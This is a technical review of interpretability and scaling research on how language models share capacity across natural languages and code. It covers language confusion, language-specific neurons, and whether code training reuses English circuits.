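Loss curves can't distinguish between these predictions. A model with 1 billion parameters and 10 languages might share 867 million parameters across all its languages and reserve another 13.3 million for each. Adding 30 languages would then take 400 million more parameters, making the model 1.4 times as large. A model with no language-specific parameters might need the same 400 million to reduce interference among 40 languages, and it would fit the law equally well.

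Testing whether scarce capacity forces languages to share components or interference pushes them into separate ones would require measuring the effects of ablation across languages in models of several sizes. Researchers could train the models on the same amount of text per language, find the components responsible for agreement in English and in Finnish, and disable each set in turn. They would then divide the damage to Finnish from disabling the English components by the damage from disabling the Finnish ones. As models grow, this ratio should fall if scarcity forces sharing and rise if interference causes separation. Because components overlap more by chance in smaller models, the researchers would also need to disable equal-sized circuits for an unrelated task and subtract the resulting damage.

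The available evidence is less direct. Longpre and colleagues measured how efficiently a model learns one language alongside another. They trained a model on the target language alone for d = 42 billion tokens, then counted the tokens, d_bi, that a model trained half on each language needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is (2d − d_bi)/d. A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed the same amount of text in the target language, and −0.2 means it needed 10% more. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, though the researchers estimated many of them from other training runs.

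In larger models, languages that helped each other helped slightly more, and languages that interfered with each other interfered much less. This fits the second prediction better, as does the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. But a larger model could also reduce interference by giving each language separate neurons, so better transfer doesn't prove that more is shared.

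### How much room a shared space needs

If capacity means the number of dimensions in a model's activations, the middle layers need surprisingly little of it for additional languages. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, prove that the necessary number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Their theorem requires three things of the space:

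- Within each language, concepts have the same order of similarity as in a good reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", the German words must follow suit.
- A word is closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, in any language.
- Every pair of points remains far enough apart to tell them apart, however many languages the space contains.

The proof builds a space that meets these requirements. It gives each concept c a vector z_c of length 1 and each language ℓ a vector u_ℓ of length r. The word for c in language ℓ is the two vectors joined end to end, divided by √(1 + r²) to keep the total length at 1. The cosine similarity between concept c in language ℓ and concept d in language m is then

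[cos(z_c, z_d) + r² cos(u_ℓ, u_m)] / (1 + r²).

Within one language, the second cosine is always 1, so it adds the same amount to every comparison and leaves the order unchanged. Across languages, translations remain closest as long as the language vectors are similar enough. If no two concepts have a cosine above γ, this holds whenever r²(1 − cos(u_ℓ, u_m)) is smaller than 1 − γ.

Language vectors must be similar but still distinct, which limits how many fit in a given number of dimensions. The number of points that fit on a sphere, separated by at least a fixed angle, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed for L languages grow only as log L. No other arrangement can do fundamentally better, because the L versions of any one concept must also remain distinct. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, and even BLOOM-560M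 has 1,024 dimensions in total.

This construction closely resembles the sum of a meaning vector and a language vector, which could explain how languages share concepts yet remain easy to identify. It shows that a suitable space exists, but not that training will produce it. It also assumes that all languages express the same concepts, a simplification that Bafna and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages. They varied whether the total amount of text was fixed, whether languages had equal shares, and whether the test covered all languages or the same 10 each time. The structure of the space deteriorated in four of the eight combinations. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text. By contrast, when 500 million tokens are divided equally, going from 10 languages to 100 cuts each language's text from 50 million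 tokens to 5 million. Part of the apparent curse is therefore a shortage of text per language.

### Declines in small models

Two other studies tried to separate capacity from the amount of data. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a character-level model with 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones, using every number of languages from 1 to 12, in many combinations. The score is 0 for leaving the text unchanged and 1 for perfect correction. The average score over 10 languages rose from 0.312 with one language to 0.316 with two, then fell to 0.191 with all 12, about 40% below the peak. Rahbar left Spanish and Italian out of the average because the model always introduced more errors than it fixed in them, but the fall is similar when they are included.

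In a control experiment, Rahbar held the total amount of training data constant, and the fall grew to 52%. He infers that the fall results from making one model serve many languages. But with a fixed total, each added language leaves less text for the others, so a shortage of data would also make the fall steeper. The main experiment did not reduce the text per language, but it capped training at 8,000 steps of 256 words. Within that limit, training could cover each word about seven times for the 12-language model and nearly 60 times for a model trained only on English. Rahbar accepts that his design can't separate the effect of less training per language from interference or a shortage of parameters.

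The task may also become ambiguous. The model reads one word at a time, and Rahbar describes no marker to identify the language. An English writer's "u" should become "you", but "u" is a standard word in Dutch and Croatian. More capacity would not resolve this if the only input is the letter. This could be one reason for the steep fall in English, from 0.384 on its own to 0.088 with all 12 languages.

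Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) used better controls in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*. Pixel models read images of text, so they avoid the problem that held back the 100-language version of XLM-R, which had to divide its vocabulary among languages. They trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 or 16 languages, using the same amount of data for each language and increasing the batch size so that the model saw each language's data equally often. Going from 4 to 16 languages still lowered performance in the original four on all five benchmarks. Adding four languages in the Latin script lowered performance about as much as adding four in new scripts.

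A model with 307 million parameters, trained on the same 16 languages, recovered all the losses. On a set of English tests, a model trained only on English scored 78.7, the small 16-language model 73.3 and the large one 79.6. This is good evidence for a limit on capacity, though each model was trained only once and the changes in batch size and learning rate could have had some effect.

Kesen and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's representation inside the models was closer to that of its translation than to that of a different sentence. In the last layer, this alignment was best with 4 languages and worst with 16. This is the opposite of what the first prediction implies, since the most crowded model should share the most. The larger model aligned languages better than the small one in its intermediate layers, but lost this advantage in the last layer. However, two languages can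 have poorly aligned representations and still use the same neurons, and the researchers did not disable any components to check for this.

The theorem and these declines are compatible because they concern different kinds of capacity. Thirty dimensions may be enough to mark 7,000 languages in a shared space, but the model must also learn to map each language's words to points in that space. If each language has 20,000 common words, 100 languages have 2 million, and the theorem does not cover the parameters needed to connect them to concepts. Those parameters are needed mainly in the layers that handle input and output in each language. A model could therefore run short of parameters in its outer layers while its middle layers still have unused dimensions. Even with enough parameters and dimensions, limited text or conflicting updates could keep training from reaching the arrangement in the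 proof.

### Separate parts by design

Developers can also build parallel machinery on purpose. Adapters add a small set of weights for each language to a model that all languages share. Rahbar describes them as the usual remedy for interference but did not test them. Since the shared weights still do most of the computation, a model with adapters is more like the old circuit with additions than a parallel circuit. Expert models separate languages further, with a complete model for each language or group of languages.

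Expert models often do better than a single shared model. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) reports that the X-ELM expert models of Blevins and colleagues (2024) outperformed jointly trained models across 16 languages and partly lifted the curse of multilinguality. Separate translation models also beat a single one for four Indian languages, but not for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian. In gemma-3-4b, experts for language families kept more reading comprehension than the joint model after shorter and gentler training.

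The outcome depends heavily on what is held equal. The table applies the ATLAS law to four languages with the same amount of text each and gives the size of the two error terms relative to those of a model with N parameters trained on one language.

| Arrangement | Total parameters | Capacity term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | N | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Four small separate models | N | 1.87 | 1.00 |
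| Four full-sized separate models | 4N | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One larger shared model | 1.4N | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Four experts with N parameters each have a smaller capacity term than one shared model with N parameters, but they have four times as many parameters in total. If the total is the same, sharing is far better. A shared model with 1.4N parameters should do slightly better than the four experts, with about a third of their total parameters. The law was not fitted to experts that start from a common multilingual model, and these may keep some of the benefit of the other languages' text.

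A developer who needs only one language can avoid sharing a model's capacity with other languages by training a new model from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared this with continuing to pretrain a model that already covered about 420 languages. Both models had 2 billion parameters. The adapted model performed better at first, but the new one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't explain why. Some of the adapted model's weights may still have been devoted to other languages, or its long earlier training may have made it slower to learn.

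Few languages have enough text for the new model to catch up. The corpus that Longpre and colleagues used contains 7.9 billion distinct tokens of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili. Even at the lower end of the range, a Hindi model would have to train on all of its text about 18 times, and a Swahili model nearly 190 times.

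## Is the choice of output language a separate mechanism?

A model that shares most of its machinery between languages still has to write each answer in one of them. Sometimes it answers wholly or partly in a language other than the one the user asked for, which is called language confusion. For example, it may reply to a Korean question in English or insert a Ukrainian word into a Korean sentence.

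If a model gives a correct answer in the wrong language, it must have worked out what to say at least partly separately from which language to say it in. Models also make the opposite error, as when LLaMA2 answered a Chinese question about Canada's capital with "Toronto", getting the language right but the content wrong. But studies of language confusion usually score only the language of an answer, not its content. Errors also don't reveal which components failed, so the better test is to change either the language or the content inside the model and see whether the other stays the same.

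### How often models use the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard benchmark, which covers 15 languages. The model should answer in the language of the prompt in the monolingual setting, and in the cross-lingual setting it is told in English to answer in another language. The main score is the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which an automatic classifier assigns every line to the right language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses this score, while *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports separate error rates for tokens, lines and whole responses.

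The level matters a great deal. Suppose a Korean answer has 300 words in ten lines, and one of the words is Ukrainian.

| Level | Test | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Share of words in the right script | 99.7% |
| Line | A classifier identifies the language of each line | All ten lines probably pass |
| Response, by classifier | A classifier identifies the language of the whole answer | Probably passes |
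| Response, strict | Every word must be in the right script | Fails |

Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, applied the strict test to four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When they ignored English words, 96.7% of responses passed, but when they counted English as an error, only 63.3% did. The first figure may be too high because ignoring English lets through answers written entirely in English, and the second may be too low because counting it penalises ordinary abbreviations and technical terms.

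Larger models also make such errors, though less often. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports stray Latin characters in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. Counting characters misses any confusion between languages that share a script, such as German and Dutch.

Fine-tuning on one language doesn't necessarily prevent language confusion. When Choo and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on instructions in a target language, the strict pass rate rose to 99.1% if they ignored English words, but fell to 47.2% if they counted them as errors. On the benchmark's monolingual prompts, 98.1% of words were still in the right script but only 62.8% of responses passed, so the models must have put a few English words in many of their answers. They may have learned this from the training data. None of these studies measured confusion after continued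 pretraining on a single new language, which could produce quite different rates.

### Changing a word's meaning or its language

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning and the language of a translation separately. They studied induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt. Some of these heads copy one token at a time, while others, which they call concept heads, copy whole words. To find concept heads, they used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output at the position just before the word and measured the probability of the word's second token. A head that makes "ax" more likely from that position is probably carrying the whole word, not just its first token.

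They compared these with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent a task the prompt shows by example. They then patched each set of heads from one translation prompt into another with different words and languages.

| Heads patched | Prompt that supplies the activations | Prompt that receives them | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | Spanish to Italian | Japanese to Chinese | The word from the Spanish prompt, in Chinese |
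| Function-vector heads | French to English | German to Russian | The word from the German prompt, in English |

Each intervention changed one property and mostly preserved the other, which is strong evidence that Llama-2-7b carries the two kinds of information separately. The concept patch worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 attention heads.

The two sets of heads partly overlap, however. Heads' scores on the two measures were weakly positively correlated, and in each of the two Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head ranked first on both lists. Function-vector heads also do more than choose a language, since disabling them worsened performance on other tasks that depend on meaning. In a translation prompt, the output language is part of the task, so these heads may be specifying the whole task, "translate into English", rather than the language alone. In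 an ordinary conversation, the model has to infer the language from the user's message and may use other heads to do so.

### The token where confusion starts

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-8B responds to ordinary prompts. Only 36.5% of its responses had every line in the right language. The rate was 99.5% for English prompts, 73% for Spanish and 8% for Hindi. When the model used the wrong language, it mostly switched to English.

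They defined a confusion point as the position of the first token in an unintended language. In one experiment, they replaced only that token with the one a multilingually fine-tuned version of the model produced for the same prompt. In another, they disabled 100 MLP neurons, about 0.02% of the total. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language, with an average over the 14 languages other than English.

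| Model | Italian | Chinese | Korean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama3-8B | 39.8 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| Token at the confusion point replaced | 87.5 | 64.1 | 48.6 | 71.4 |
| 100 neurons disabled | 95.3 | 89.4 | 40.3 | 77.8 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

Replacing one token doubled the average, so the words a model has already written must strongly influence the language of what it writes next. A small error at the start can therefore lead the model to write the whole answer in English.

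Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens to read the model's predictions at each layer just before a confusion point. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. In the last few layers, tokens in the target language overtook them when the model went on to answer correctly, but not when it was about to switch. The researchers had sorted the examples by output, so the two groups were bound to differ in the final layer. The more informative result is that they didn't diverge until the last few layers.

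They then scored each neuron by how much it directly raised the log probability of the token at the confusion point:

Imp(v) = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A),

where w is that token, h the residual stream entering the layer, A the output of the layer's attention heads and v the neuron's contribution. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the final layers. This result partly follows from the method, because the score ignores any effect that an early neuron has through later layers.

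The ablation is better evidence. The table shows the result of disabling the neurons whose importance fell most after multilingual tuning. Disabling the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the top scorers instead left the average unchanged at 35.8%, so the improvement depended on choosing the right late neurons. Disabling the neurons in the table hardly affected accuracy on sentiment analysis, which went from 98.4% to 98.2%, and lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference from 46.4% to 44.9%. The model had evidently been able to write Italian and Chinese all along, but these neurons made it favour English.

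Nie and colleagues overstate their result when they describe neuron editing as matching multilingual tuning for most languages. Even excluding Korean, tuning beat editing by more than 10 points in most languages. They also leave English out of the editing results, so it is unclear whether the edited model could still answer English prompts in English.

### Suppressing a language as a group

Training a model at the point where it switches to the wrong language gives further evidence that language choice is partly separate from other abilities. Choo and colleagues generated a response, found its first wrong-language token, and trained the model to favour right-language tokens among the most probable candidates at that position. This raised the strict pass rate to 99.2% when they ignored English, while average accuracy on other tasks fell only from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced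 that accuracy to 50.7%.

The training also affected tokens outside the candidate list. In a test on 100 prompts, training on eight candidates, three of them in the wrong language, also made seven other wrong-language tokens less likely. The training must have suppressed wrong-language tokens as a group, because right-language tokens outside the list became more likely overall in the main experiments. If the training had only raised the probability of the favoured candidates, less would have been left for those tokens too. We would expect this group effect if a few components promote many words of one language together.

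### Shared heads in models of three sizes

These results don't show whether each language has its own components for this purpose. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for attention heads that carry information about the output language in Gaperon, a family of English–French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They split 1,000 English passages into a context and a continuation, then translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. A German continuation is unlikely after an English context. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average over German contexts and measured how much more likely the first token of the German continuation became. Averaging over many passages removes most of their content and leaves mainly their shared language.

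A small set of heads, mostly in later layers, had large effects in every language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads (a Jaccard index of 0.33 to 0.67, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance). One head studied more closely in each model gave nearly unrelated outputs for French and German (their cosine similarity was closer to 0 than to 1), so the same head can carry a different signal for each language.

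French was an exception. Its heads overlapped less with those of the other languages, and disabling language heads hardly affected French in the two larger models, although it made German text much harder to predict. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default or given the models redundant ways to produce it. A default language could also need less of a signal, as English seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

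The ablations disabled only the language heads that responded both to ordinary context and to the planted Latin phrases that make the models switch to French or German. Italian and Spanish had no planted phrases but used many of the same heads, so the planting does not fully explain the sharing. However, all the languages use the Latin script. Random draws of heads are also a weak baseline, and heads that carry another property of the context, such as formality, would be a stricter comparison.

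### Early or late?

The experiments on Llama3-8B suggest that the output language is chosen in the last few layers, but Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Arithmetics* that this may depend on the model. They asked six simple questions in 21 languages and used the logit lens with a language classifier to estimate which languages were most likely at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the target language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30 of 32, and the predictions became more evenly spread over languages from about layer 20. In the more multilingual Aya-Expanse models, the target language was weakly present throughout, and the predictions started out spread over many languages and gradually narrowed to one.

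This is limited evidence for two different accounts, because probes of a model's internal language often disagree. Llama-3.1 was also a base model, while Aya-Expanse was instruction-tuned, so the contrast may not come from multilingual training alone.

Interventions suggest that the two accounts may describe parts of the same process. Swapping language features in the first few layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the language of its answer, and changing late-layer features in small multilingual models changed the language of theirs. In Gaperon, a representation of the planted phrases formed within the first quarter of the layers, but the attention heads that responded to it were mostly much later. A model could detect early which language the context requires, use attention heads to carry this information to the position where it generates text, and convert it into words in its last MLPs.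 A failure at any of these steps could cause language confusion, and in Llama3-8B the last step seems to be the weak one.

### Why studies of language-specific neurons disagree

Studies also disagree about where language-specific neurons are. Gurgurov and colleagues found them mainly in layers 17 to 28 of Llama-3.1, with few in the early layers. They cite three studies from 2024 that reported clusters near both the input and the output, mostly in older models such as Llama-2. They suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain the discrepancy. Training data is a plausible factor, since one of those studies found language-specific neurons mainly in the late layers of BLOOM, which was more multilingual than Llama-2.

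The definition of a language-specific neuron is also likely to matter. Gurgurov and colleagues used entropy to select neurons whose activity was concentrated in a few languages, as Harrasse and colleagues did for features. Which neurons are selected depends on the languages in the study. A neuron active only in Danish and Swedish, and equally often in each, has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, if the study includes both languages, but 0 if it includes only Danish. The cut-off matters too. With the strictest of five cut-offs, Llama-3.1 had 61 neurons for English and 1,492 for Tibetan.

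Ordinary text creates a further ambiguity, because the language a model reads is usually also the language it has to predict. A neuron that detects Japanese and one that helps to write it may be active on the same tokens. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, tried to separate the two roles by looking at what neurons do. They averaged activations to find a central point C for each language and for the space that it shares with English. They then scored a neuron by how much its output moved the residual stream towards one of these points:

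Score = cos(h + A + v, C) − cos(h + A, C),

averaged over sentences, where h, A and v have the same meaning as in the importance score. They looked for neurons leading into the shared space in the first 20 layers of LLaMA3-8B and for neurons leading out of it in the last 12.

Neurons leading in were mostly not specific to one language. Those leading out were more specific and lay mainly in the final layer, though Tezuka and Inoue searched for them only in late layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between activity and language for the top 100 neurons leading in was 0.16 for Japanese and at most 0.05 for Dutch, Korean and Italian. For neurons leading out, it ranged from 0.19 for Italian to 0.40 for Japanese. A study that selects language-specific neurons will therefore tend to find the ones that help with writing and miss many that help with reading.

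### One route with separate signals

The evidence fits something between a single mechanism and one mechanism per language. Languages appear to largely share the attention heads that carry the output language, though the signals in those heads differ by language. They share fewer of the neurons that turn these signals into words, except when the languages are related. Among the top 1,000 neurons leading out of the shared space, the Jaccard index was 0.51 for Dutch and Italian but 0.23 for Dutch and Japanese. In Llama-3.1, Swedish and Danish shared 290 language-specific neurons, well over half of each language's total, while languages in non-Latin scripts shared few neurons with Latin-script ones.

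The languages also seem to compete. When Gurgurov and colleagues disabled the English neurons in Llama-3.1, some answers to English questions came out in Spanish, French or Russian. As they disabled more languages, answers shifted to others, including Arabic, Chinese and Thai, though some stayed in English. If a single switch selected the language, it would be more likely to fail altogether than to fall back on other languages.

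A mostly English model that learns Finnish may therefore be able to reuse the heads that carry the output language. It would still need to learn a signal for Finnish that these heads can carry, and late neurons that turn it into Finnish words. The signal would have to be strong enough to overcome the preference for English. This would be the second of the four outcomes, an old circuit with additions, but nobody has traced these heads before and after continued pretraining. The need for new late components could also partly explain why restoring a model's late layers damages translation so badly.

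Adding the signal is not enough if the model writes the language poorly. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1 answer in a chosen language by disabling the neurons for the language of the question and adding the typical activations of the chosen one. This worked in 55.4% of cases at best, and it worked better for languages such as German and Japanese than for those with little training text. A model may need to learn less to read a new language than to write it, since neurons leading into the shared space overlapped more between languages than those leading out.

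Training on Finnish alone would also do little to teach a model when to use Finnish. Every next token is Finnish, so the model can reduce its error by favouring Finnish words in every context. It might then answer English questions in Finnish, just as the small English–French model almost stopped writing French within 100 steps of English-only training. If the training data also includes English, the model must use the context to tell which language comes next in order to predict both well. Old data may therefore be needed to control the output language, even where the model could learn to write Finnish without it.

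## Does training on code use natural-language circuits?

Code shares many of its words with English. Python programs contain "if", "while" and "return", and programmers choose variable names such as "total" and write comments in ordinary prose. But the syntax is formal, and one missing bracket can stop a program from running. A model must also track variables exactly. If a program sets x to 3, sets y to x and then sets x to 5, the model has to track that y is still 3. English text requires this only occasionally, such as when a story follows who has a key. If models share circuits wherever two languages need the same operation, a model processing code should reuse the heads that track people and objects in English, but have little use for the circuits that handle subject–verb agreement.

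Code is also rarely new to a model. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts the share of code in Llama 2's pretraining data at roughly 8%, more than 200 times the share of Basque. Meta built Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. According to *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025), 85% of these were code, 8% were discussions of code, and 7% were natural language, which Meta included to preserve the model's understanding of it. Llama 2's existing ability with code and the natural language in the new training data favour reuse, but the size of the update, roughly 100 times that of the Basque training, makes reuse less likely.

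It is also unclear which circuits Code Llama reuses, because Llama 2 had already been trained on some code. Code Llama may rely on circuits that Llama 2 developed for English or on those it developed for code.

### English words in the middle layers

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu et al., 2025) studied Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt showed four short pieces of code with translations into another programming language, then a fifth to translate. The researchers supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so an error in one token couldn't affect later predictions. They applied the logit lens at each layer, took the ten most probable tokens, and checked them against an English dictionary and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

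Neither English words nor keywords had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15 of 32, both became more probable than the correct token, then declined as the correct token became the most probable. In one example, Code Llama translated a loop from Java into Rust, which marks a range of numbers with two dots. Its intermediate layers favoured words such as "range" and "until" where the dots belonged, though these are not keywords in either language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar case in Llama 2, whose middle layers favoured "and" at the commas in a Python list.

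Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the models' concept space is closest to English, including English words used as programming keywords. Their count is biased towards this conclusion, because a dictionary contains far more words than a list of keywords and the logit lens tends to favour English. Words that fit the meaning of the code, such as "range", are better evidence that code and English share some representations.

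Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested this sharing by intervening on model activations. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts in several forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation, and ran them through five base models. They then copied the activation at the last token of the English version into the run on another version. Averaged over layers, 16–22% of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same in Python, compared with 65–73% in mathematical notation. Yuan and Su attribute the gap to the difference between describing reasoning and giving a procedure for it.

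However, only 27–50% of the tokens stayed the same in Chinese, so the measure doesn't mainly reflect shared meaning. A patch in a late layer carries over the English next token, and a Python function probably continues differently from a sentence or a formula. Yuan and Su also found ten directions per model that represent the concept more than its form. Replacing only these preserved 90–96% of the top tokens, but replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. The high figure therefore shows that the swap did little harm, which isn't evidence that the model used the English reasoning to process code.

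### Neurons for one programming language

Kargaran and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons by running both models on code in 11 programming languages and on English Wikipedia. They selected MLP neurons by entropy, as other researchers have done for natural languages. They selected the same number for every language, about 400 in the main test, then disabled each language's set and measured perplexity in all 12 languages.

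Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, next to the output. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) likewise places language-specific syntax in the lower layers and meanings shared across programming languages in the middle ones. The exact depth varies by model, though. *What, Where, and How* matched seven constructs in Python and Rust and found shared neurons for six of them in Qwen2.5-Coder and all seven in DeepSeek-Coder. The signal specific to a construct was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek.

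For most languages, disabling the neurons that Kargaran and colleagues had selected for that language in Llama 3.1 harmed it clearly more than the others. The difference was much smaller for C# and Java, whose representations were most similar to those of the other programming languages. This may be because the same number of neurons was selected for each language. If C# has few neurons of its own, its list has to include shared ones, and disabling them also harms Java and C++.

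Disabling the English neurons hardly affected the programming languages, whereas Kargaran and colleagues note that it is difficult to find English neurons that other natural languages don't need. But the method can't show how much machinery English and code share, because it selects neurons that are rarely active on code. It would exclude any neuron that tracks both the owner of a key in a story and the value of x in a program. The result therefore doesn't establish that code depends less on English machinery than French does.

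In Code Llama, English was the only language with clearly effective neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that long training on code made the programming languages share neurons. Comparing Code Llama with Llama 3.1 cannot test this, because Code Llama was built from Llama 2. Repeating the analysis on Llama 2 would show whether the languages already shared neurons before the training on code.

### Better entity tracking after code training

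In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared base models with versions of the same models trained further on code. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then list up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another. The model must then state the final contents of each box.

Code training clearly helped Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B with boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Neither Llama 2 7B nor its code-trained version did better than a random baseline once a box's contents had changed. Kim and colleagues suggest that both model size and the amount of code matter, since DeepSeek-Coder was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Code Llama on 500 billion.

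The comparison includes no model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so part of the gain may come from more training of any kind. Training Code Llama further on mathematics made little difference. The resulting model, Llemma 34B, scored 47.9% on changed boxes, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. This is some evidence against a general effect of longer training, but Llemma started from a model that had already benefited from training on code.

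It is tempting to explain these gains by the original entity-tracking circuit, which fine-tuning on arithmetic seemed to strengthen. But that circuit comes from a task in which nothing moves, so the model only has to find the right box in the initial description. Kim and colleagues retested two of the models from that study on their own version of the task:

| Model | Unchanged boxes (%) | Changed boxes (%) |
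|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 97.9 | 4.3 |
| FLoat-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic | 89.3 | 5.9 |

Neither model beat the random baseline on changed boxes. A circuit for looking up an object's initial location is evidently not enough to track its movements. Code Llama could have kept all of the old circuit and improved because of other components that update the contents of a box. Kim and colleagues measured only the models' answers and left the mechanism to future work.

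Two other studies looked inside models before and after code training, but neither tracked a circuit through that training. *CodeSCM* (2025) took representations of programming problems and their correct solutions from Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B and projected them into three dimensions. The problems and solutions formed nearly separate clusters in Llama 2 but were closer together in Code Llama. Shared circuits could cause this change, but so could separate circuits that produce outputs in a common format.

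*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traced how models work out the result of short Python programs. A linear probe could usually decode the answer several layers before the model's own remaining layers could use it, with an average gap of 10.7 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The researchers applied these measures to 16 models and compared coder models with base models. However, the measures identify only the layers where an answer forms, and the researchers analysed individual components only in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

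### What code teaches without English

Another question is what a model learns from code when it has no English to build on. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 models from scratch with the GPT-2 small architecture, five on each of five types of text: TinyStories (a collection of simple English stories), Python, C, assembly language, and machine code written as text. Parra then fitted a regression from each model's activations on English text to the brain responses of people who had read or heard the same text. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data, averaged over all 12 layers.

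| Brain data | Untrained models | Code models | English models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, sentences grouped by topic | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Brain scans, isolated sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Brain scans, spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes on the brain, sentences read word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The English models did significantly better than the code models on the two datasets that pair written sentences with brain scans, but not on the other two. The code models scored about the same as untrained models on all four datasets. The English models' lead over untrained models was not significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because there were only three untrained models. The number of passes over the training data also varied, from nearly seven for the Python files to about a third of a pass for the assembly code.

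The code models also learned little English grammar. They chose the acceptable sentence in 53–55% of BLiMP pairs, where guessing gives 50%, while the English model chose it in 64%, with one training run per type of text. Code alone therefore seems a poor substitute for English, even though Python programs contain many English words.

Parra's comparison doesn't show whether an English model reuses its circuits when it learns code, because the code models started from random weights and had no English circuits to reuse. The brain data also come entirely from people processing English, and the comparison doesn't test how any of the models process code.

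One of Parra's follow-up experiments does involve adaptation, but from code to English. Retraining the embeddings of code models on English, with every layer frozen, raised their average score on the topic-grouped sentences by 0.028, compared with 0.002 for an equal amount of retraining on their own type of code. The frozen layers may therefore have been partly usable for English, but the new embeddings alone could also account for some of the gain.

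*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that components can carry over from formal languages to natural language. When models were trained on artificial formal languages and then on English, attention heads that formed in the first stage remained crucial for English syntax. With the first stage, a model with 1 billion parameters also needed 33% less training in total to reach the same loss. This resembles reuse more closely than any of the comparisons of code models, but these formal languages are much simpler than code, and Code Llama was trained in the reverse order, with natural language first.

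### The missing experiment

None of these studies identifies a circuit in a general model and then tests the same components in its code-trained descendant. Suitable pairs of models already exist. Besides Llama 2 and Code Llama, the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes code models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all derived from Qwen2.5. The experiment would need a task with the same structure in prose and Python, such as following a key that passes from Ann to Bob and a value that passes from one variable to another. It could have four steps:

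1. Find the heads and MLPs that track changes in the base model, once for prose and once for Python.
2. Run each of these circuits in the code-trained model, with everything else replaced by its average, and test it on both forms of the task.
3. Disable each circuit in the intact code-trained model. If the model uses its English circuit for code, disabling the prose circuit should damage tracking in Python about as much as in prose.
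4. Copy the circuit's activations from the code-trained model into the base model on the same prose prompts. If the base model then tracks changes much better, code training has improved what the old components compute or the input they receive.

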